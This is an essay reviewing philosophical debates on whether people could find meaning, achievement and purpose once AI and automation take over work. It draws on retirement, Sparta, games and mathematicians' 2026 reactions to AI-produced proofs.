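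Cholbi thinks governments facing a shortage of work should give less weight to people's desire for it, but he accepts that losing work could cause widespread distress. He therefore wants a "soft landing", with shorter working weeks, earlier retirement, less focus on careers at school, and welfare that does not depend on looking for a job. Most of these reforms would help even people who really want to work, because they would make it easier to live without a job when jobs are scarce.

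### The case against the work ethic

The political theorist Kathi Weeks and the sociologist David Frayne, both of whom Cholbi draws on, also criticise the belief that everyone should want to work. Weeks describes a work ethic that puts paid work at the centre of life and involves "the affirmation of work as an end in itself". Frayne calls the belief a "work dogma" and argues that people in societies built around work can hardly imagine any other way to organise them. *Beyond the work-centred society* (Lewis, 2018) gives the example of the British Labour politician Chuka Umunna, who said that losing work robs people of the "meaning and purpose of life".

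According to these critics, the work ethic stops people from asking how much work is worth doing. Politicians on the left and right promise jobs but seldom ask whether the jobs will make anyone freer or happier. Parents worry if a daughter has no career plan, but not if her career leaves her no time for friends. People also count the benefits of work more carefully than its drawbacks. Cholbi reports that commuting takes an average US worker about 180 hours and $2,600 a year. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, commuting adds 9 percent in unpaid time.

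This is a good argument for comparing work fairly with the alternatives, but it does not show that freedom from work would be better. Danaher tries to show this by arguing that jobs are "structurally bad", partly because they involve entrenched hierarchies and leave workers little autonomy. But a society could reduce these problems by giving workers more say or shorter hours, as Deranty would prefer. It would also be unfair to compare ordinary jobs with ideal leisure. A supermarket cashier might well be happier spending her days painting with friends, but less happy spending them alone with her phone.

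Most workers in Jacobs's survey liked the idea of not having to work while still receiving full pay, but this might suit a tired 58-year-old builder better than his 20-year-old apprentice.

### Meaning that people have built up over years

Scripter accepts Susskind's view that people could lead meaningful lives without jobs, but still thinks that losing work to AI would do serious harm. He is concerned with a transitional period when many people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. The harm to those without work comes partly from the society around them and partly from their own histories.

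Scripter calls society's influence the "embeddedness of meaning". In a society that treats a job as proof of success and contribution, people who lose theirs may come to see themselves as failures or freeloaders. Employers also provide the equipment, colleagues and organisation that people need for some achievements, such as building a motorway bridge, which an engineer can't do as a hobby.

Scripter also argues that meaning is "thick", in the sense that it comes from commitments people have built up over time. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", which help to give a person's life its meaning, and on theories that tie meaning to identity. One of these is Cholbi's own account of grief, in which people grieve for those in whom they have invested part of their identity. Scripter extends this idea to careers. People can form new commitments, but not simply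 by deciding to, and some never manage to. Other sources of meaning may therefore exist that a particular person is unable to use, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem.

He distinguishes two kinds of loss. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. A cabinetmaker of 50 who learned his trade at 16 suffers a whack if his workshop closes overnight, but he may find a similar job in the next town. If machines take over the whole trade, he also suffers a wipe, because there is no work for him at any workshop.

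Suppose a cabinetmaker who has lost his work has a secure income, takes up coaching, and after eight years finds it as meaningful as cabinetmaking. Danaher's claim that the cabinetmaker could find the goods of work elsewhere would then be true. But he would still have lost something, just as a widower who remarries may be very happy but has still lost his first wife. The cabinetmaker would have spent eight years with less meaning in his life, and coaching would not continue what he spent 34 years learning.

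However, the cabinetmaker could keep making furniture at home. He may lose little if he mainly loved the wood and the joints, but a great deal if he mainly valued having customers who needed his tables and apprentices who needed his advice. Scripter's own example of long-distance truck drivers supports his argument better, since hardly anyone can drive a loaded truck across a country as a hobby.

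A girl who is four today has no occupation to lose. If few adults have jobs by the time she grows up, and nobody thinks less of those who don't, neither of Scripter's reasons will apply to her. He cites the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who notes that future generations who have never known work may have nothing to lament. But the change may still be incomplete when she grows up. If half of all adults still have jobs in 2044, when she is 22, and look down on the rest, she would lack respect without a job even though she had never lost one. If she had also spent years training for a profession that disappeared as she qualified, she would lose part of her identity too.

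The harm Scripter describes could therefore last longer than one generation, but only as long as the transition does. He does not claim that it would be permanent, which would require a different argument showing that work provides something nothing else can. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* takes a position between his and Danaher's, arguing that a life without wage work loses some specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough.

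Scripter also does not estimate how many people would fail to adapt. The newly unemployed Germans Lawes and colleagues studied showed no large immediate fall in purpose, but most of them could hope to find similar work again, so they had not suffered a wipe. Many other upheavals, such as emigration, also cut people off from commitments built up over years, and many people recover. His argument is a good reason to slow the change and help those it hurts, but a much weaker reason to preserve the cabinetmaker's trade for the four-year-old.

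### People who already live without paid work

Many people live without paid work today, and others did in the past, so the dispute need not rest on imagined cases alone.

Retirement lowers people's sense of purpose only slightly on average, and long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired. But most retirees worked for decades first. A retired nurse can still think of herself as a nurse, so retirement does not show how someone who had never had an occupation would fare.

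The citizens of ancient Sparta never practised a trade. Plutarch writes in *Lycurgus* that they had abundant leisure because the law forbade them any manual craft, while the helots, a subject population, farmed their land. The citizens still followed a prescribed routine and served the state, for instance by supervising and teaching boys. If Plutarch is right, a society can give people structure, shared goals and status without wages. But he wrote centuries later and admired much of what he described, and Sparta's citizens owed their leisure and part of their status to the people they ruled.

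Later leisured classes had more freedom and a mixed record. Russell credits them with nearly all what we call civilisation, but adds that for one Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought of anything cleverer than fox hunting and punishing poachers. Keynes thought most of the idle rich had failed "disastrously". Neither measured purpose, and people can find great purpose in pursuits such as fox hunting. Their record does suggest that free time and money alone do not make most people scholars or artists. But these people also had servants and could feel superior to everyone who had to work.

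Full-time carers provide the best evidence that purpose does not need a wage. A father who looks after a disabled son has a demanding task, a full day and someone who depends on him. But caring is still work in the ordinary sense, so his case does not show that people could do without work altogether. Unpaid work also does not always give people everything they got from a job. The women of Marienthal had households to run and still missed the company they had found in the factory.

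| Group | Who supports them | What gives them standing |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Mostly younger workers, and their own savings | Age and past work |
| Spartan citizens | Helots | Citizenship and public service |
| Country gentlemen | Tenants and servants | Birth and land |
| Full-time carers | Often a partner's wage or the state | The people they care for, though often not society |
| Everyone in a society without work | Machines | Unknown |

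In each of the first four groups, people live on what others produce. Most of them have also worked for a long time, ranked above those who work, or had necessary work of their own. None of these three conditions would hold for people who grew up in a society without work. A closer test would have to give a whole community secure incomes for long enough that its children grew up without expecting to need a job.

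## What is left if machines do everything better

Suppose a machinist whose factory has closed finds purpose in coaching young footballers at a local club that needs a coach. Then a machine becomes better at coaching. It tracks every child's weaker foot, never loses its temper and costs the club nothing, and the children improve faster with it. He would then lose his second source of purpose much as he lost his first. A guaranteed income would not help him find a third if machines were also better at research, art and caring for old people.

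If machines did everything better, that would be a harder problem than unemployment. The reply that people can find purpose in volunteering or care is convincing only while those activities need people. In 2026 this is still a thought experiment for most activities, since nobody can buy a machine that, for example, coaches children's football well, but it has begun to happen in mathematics.

### What makes a result someone's achievement

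Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe one part of the loss as an achievement gap: people lose chances to deserve credit for a result because machines produce it. They think the size of an achievement depends on four things:

- *Value.* The better the result, the greater the achievement.
- *Contribution.* The person must have brought the result about, and not by luck. A lottery winner has not achieved her wealth.
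- *Cost.* Effort, time and training all count. A professional runner may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but she has paid for that with years of practice.
- *Voluntariness.* A result usually counts for less if someone forced the person to produce it.

If a machine takes over a machinist's whole job, he no longer contributes to the work. If he keeps part of the job, his credit for the work depends on which part.

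| The machinist's new role | What he does | What he can take credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Plans the part, which the machine then cuts | Much of the result |
| Maintenance worker | Keeps the machine running | The result, but only indirectly |
| Order-follower | Loads metal where the software tells him to | Little beyond his own effort |

Danaher and Nyholm compare maintenance workers to a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't play. Designers keep the most credit, but few workers become designers, and even designers can lose credit. The programmers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not think of its winning moves and were surprised by some of them.

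*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, shares their general worry about automation but argues that their case for an achievement gap relies on ambiguous concepts. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation can open such gaps from a stronger one. The weak claim is hard to deny, but it need not be alarming. Calculators ended most people's chances to win credit for long division, but engineers used them to design things that nobody could have designed by hand. People have fewer chances to achieve something overall only if machines take the new tasks as well as the old ones.

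The achievement gap also differs from the loss in Gans's model. His translator, who is employed but replaceable, still deserves credit for a leaflet she translates herself, because it took skill and effort. People can therefore still achieve things when machines are better than they are, although it is much harder for them to remain needed.

### Trying when a machine would succeed anyway

The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther call machines "superefficient" if they do the necessary work faster and more reliably than people, whether or not the machines are intelligent. They think such machines could threaten meaning even if it came from what people aim at rather than what they bring about, because an aim can give meaning only if the person has a realistic chance of reaching it.

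Their example is Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever and watch it roll down again. After enough attempts, it becomes irrational for him even to intend to leave the boulder at the top. They argue that it would be just as irrational to intend to contribute through work in a fully automated economy. People would face a "striving gap" as well as an achievement gap.

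If machines did everything better, people could no longer achieve some of their aims, but they could still achieve others. A baker could not save her village from hunger if machines already fed everyone, but she could still bake a good loaf for her sister.

Danaher's own solution, in his book *Automation and Utopia*, is a life built around games, in a broad sense. Knell and Rüther accept that games could make people happy and develop their abilities, but they doubt that games give life meaning, because the results are trivial. They imagine that the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top after a million failures. He would then have a reachable goal and an enormous artificial obstacle, which is roughly what a game is, but his task would still look pointless.

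Comparing games to Sisyphus's task is unfair. He did not choose the task, makes no decisions in it, and has no opponent or teammate. A chess player chooses to play, makes decisions, and faces an opponent, so a person can consistently find his life empty and hers worthwhile.

Knell and Rüther offer two alternatives. One is for many more people to work in nursing, childcare and therapy, where personal attention is part of what the patient or child receives. This works only if people still want a person's attention when a machine is more patient. The other is to appreciate what others have achieved, for example by following a great proof or listening closely to a symphony. No machine can make that impossible, and better machines would produce more to appreciate. But appreciation would be a poor substitute for people who also want to make things.

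### When nothing needs doing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), distinguishes a world in which nobody needs a job from one in which nobody needs to do anything for a practical purpose. Most defenders of a life without work have the first world in mind. People there would still have reason to run to get fit, study to learn Spanish and cook to eat. More advanced technology could remove these reasons too.

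| Activity | Practical reason that survives the end of jobs | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Going for a run | Staying healthy | A drug with the same effects |
| Learning Spanish | Talking to people in Madrid | Perfect instant translation |
| Cooking | Having dinner | A better cook that never tires |
| Putting a child to bed | The child needs comfort | A gentler and more patient machine |

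The last row is the most disturbing. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recounts Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might give up much of child-rearing, because a parent who sometimes snaps at a child would be selfish to get in the way of a robot that never does. Lederman is not sure this is right, because many of a child's needs are small, and the value of people looking after each other might outweigh their doing it less well. Another reason for doubt is that a child who wants her father to read to her does not simply want somebody to read well, so the robot would not be giving her the same thing.

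Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive even in this second world. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also have purposes. They would invent some of these, as players do when they start a game, and others would come from their ties to other people and to traditions. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her ninetieth birthday, no machine can do it for him. But if she had asked only to give him something to do, he might feel that they were both playing a game.

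### Games as a way of life

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defended games and defined playing one as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Carrying the ball to the hole would be the efficient way to get it there, but golfers accept rules that forbid this because the rules make golf possible. Many activities count as games by this definition. Lederman, who prefers the term "artificial projects", includes the race to the South Pole between Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott.

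Suits imagined a utopia in which machines met every need, and argued that games would be the only thing left to do. A man who built a house there, when perfect houses were free, would be playing at carpentry. Suits concluded that an ideal life would consist of playing games. This goes too far, because people could also swim in a warm sea or talk to old friends, and neither requires the unnecessary obstacles that make an activity a game. Games would more plausibly be the main source of difficulty in such a life, and so of the satisfaction people get from mastering something hard.

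Chess shows that a far stronger machine need not ruin a game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular. A player wants to beat a human opponent within the rules, and a computer that could beat them both doesn't change that. Lederman also knows of nobody who gave up the high jump because aeroplanes can go higher.

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, explaining that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had wanted to be the best at Go, and a machine can take that away from someone as completely as it can take a job. Most players had less to lose because they never had a chance of being the best.

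A reader of Lederman's essay objected that sport is a misleading comparison because spectators want to see a human jump, while readers of a novel or users of a theorem want the finished product and care little about who made it. Lederman replied that people could change what they value. Perhaps they could, but unlike a high jumper, who already has an audience, a novelist who wants readers would have to wait for that change.

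Chess is also weak evidence that games could fill a life. Today's players have jobs, children or exams to return to, and some of them love chess because it gives them a break from things that matter. If nothing else in their lives were difficult, the game might mean more to them or much less.

### Being needed

The most serious objection to a life of games is that overcoming obstacles people choose for themselves can't replace being needed. If rescue drones reached every wreck sooner than a volunteer lifeboat crew, the crew could still keep their skill, courage and company by holding races and practising in heavy seas, but nobody's life would depend on them.

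Games create needs of their own. A goalkeeper who oversleeps lets down ten teammates, and a string quartet can't rehearse without its cellist. The machinist's football club always met needs of this kind, since an under-twelves' cup has no practical use. But these needs exist only because other people have decided to play, so meeting them will not satisfy someone who wants to relieve suffering.

Lederman agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss. But he thinks love, friendship, art and chosen projects could more than make up for it, and he calls it narcissism to regret the end of disease because it deprives somebody of the chance to be a hero. He is surely right that nobody should keep a disease alive to give doctors a purpose. A world without disease would be better overall, but the former doctors might still find less purpose in it.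 Lederman partly concedes this, since he expects to grieve for the world he grew up in and doubts that people raised as he was could feel proud of a life of family, art and games.

Suits had doubts as well. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, his hero has a vision in which the people of utopia discover that they have only been playing and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that scientists need to solve long-solved problems again.

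### Which aims a better machine defeats

Whether a better machine makes an activity pointless depends on what the person wanted from it.

| Aim | Example | What a better machine does to it |
|---|---|---|
| A result that anyone could supply | A cured patient | Achieves it, so nobody needs the person's effort |
| A result that must be one's own | Running a marathon | Nothing, unless the person wanted to be the best or the first |
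| Understanding | Seeing why a theorem is true | Can help, but can't understand it on the person's behalf |
| A relationship in which the particular person matters | Visiting an old friend | Can take over the practical tasks, but can't be that friend |

Many activities combine several of these aims. A nurse may want her patient to recover, want to do the job well herself, and also be fond of him. If a machine could do the job better, his recovery would no longer give her a reason to do it, doing it well would become something like a game, and her fondness for him would hardly be affected. How much purpose she lost would depend on how much of it came from each.

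Lederman tries to defend part of the first row by arguing that discovery itself matters less than it seems. He reasons that Alexander Fleming's life would have been no worse if an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, because Fleming would still have been the one who saved people. This is a good argument that being first is unimportant, but it offers little comfort about machines. The alien kept penicillin to itself, whereas Fleming would have saved nobody if a machine had already supplied it to every pharmacy.

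He also suggests that people will always have the task of becoming a particular person, with their own humour, patience and tastes. This task belongs in the second row because a character a machine designed for someone would not be their own work. But many people form their characters by dealing with things that matter to others, so the task may be harder in a world where few things matter to others.

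### What mathematicians want from mathematics

Mathematicians are among the first to face these questions personally. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) report that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) mentions AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and problems of similar stature, and describes his colleagues as both fascinated and uneasy.

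On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that machines can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

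The medallists' argument depends on how mathematicians used to solve famous problems. A solution almost always required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could appear in a textbook. A solved problem was therefore a reliable sign that people had understood something. A machine can produce the solution without anyone going through these steps, and the medallists fear that a flood of such answers could crowd out new ideas.

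According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), more than 7,000 people signed the original statement within a week. One response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

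*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Bill Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012, as saying that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. This history counts against the cynical view that the medallists are playing down proofs only because machines have become good at them. But the profession did not reward people as if it agreed with Thurston. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) notes that almost every paper and doctoral thesis has a main theorem, and that solving an open problem has carried special weight.

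Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives another reason for doubt. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want to understand and use problems as the means. He did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also reports that his group in Cambridge, which studies how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do it, lost one of its main motivations when language models succeeded without those insights. He still finds the question interesting.

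A mathematician who mainly wants the answer to a problem has no reason to keep working on it once a machine has solved it. One who wants to solve it herself can choose not to look at the machine's proof, but she can no longer be first. Etingof and Gerovitch think the profession should give up this "ownership culture" of priority and publication records anyway. Mathematicians who want to understand may even benefit, because machines will produce more mathematics for them to understand.

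But understanding often comes from struggling with a problem, and a machine can remove the reason to struggle. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, and then the differences between those differences:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences of the differences: 12, 18, 24
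- Once more: 6, 6

He found that fourth powers, fifth powers and so on also end in a constant row, which for *n*th powers is always *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. He had not proved the theorem, but he later understood the subject much better than if a teacher had just told him the rule. A child today can still play with the cubes first, but she has to want to, because a chatbot can give her the rule in seconds.

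Other mathematicians doubt that the subject has a single goal. Litt sees no consensus, since some of his colleagues want to solve problems and others regard mathematics as play or poetry. Even if a machine asked deep questions and explained its answers beautifully, he thinks people would still need human mathematicians, provided they valued human understanding. Braverman similarly says that machine output does not make mathematics meaningless for those who do it for insight, sport or joy, because its value lies in people taking part. He adds that machines can't decide what matters to people, and that society will need many mathematically trained people if humans are to stay in charge. That would be a real need rather than a game for as long as people can check what the machines do.

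In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász says that he and many of his colleagues fear for their jobs, and that his colleagues often confuse this fear with the question of what mathematics is for. A mathematician's understanding can be worth having even if nobody will pay her to acquire it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give academic credit for new and compelling explanations, much as they have for proofs of open problems. This could help mathematicians keep their jobs as long as people explain mathematics better than machines do. If machines became better at explaining too, anyone could use them to supply explanations, except to students who wanted to learn from a particular teacher.
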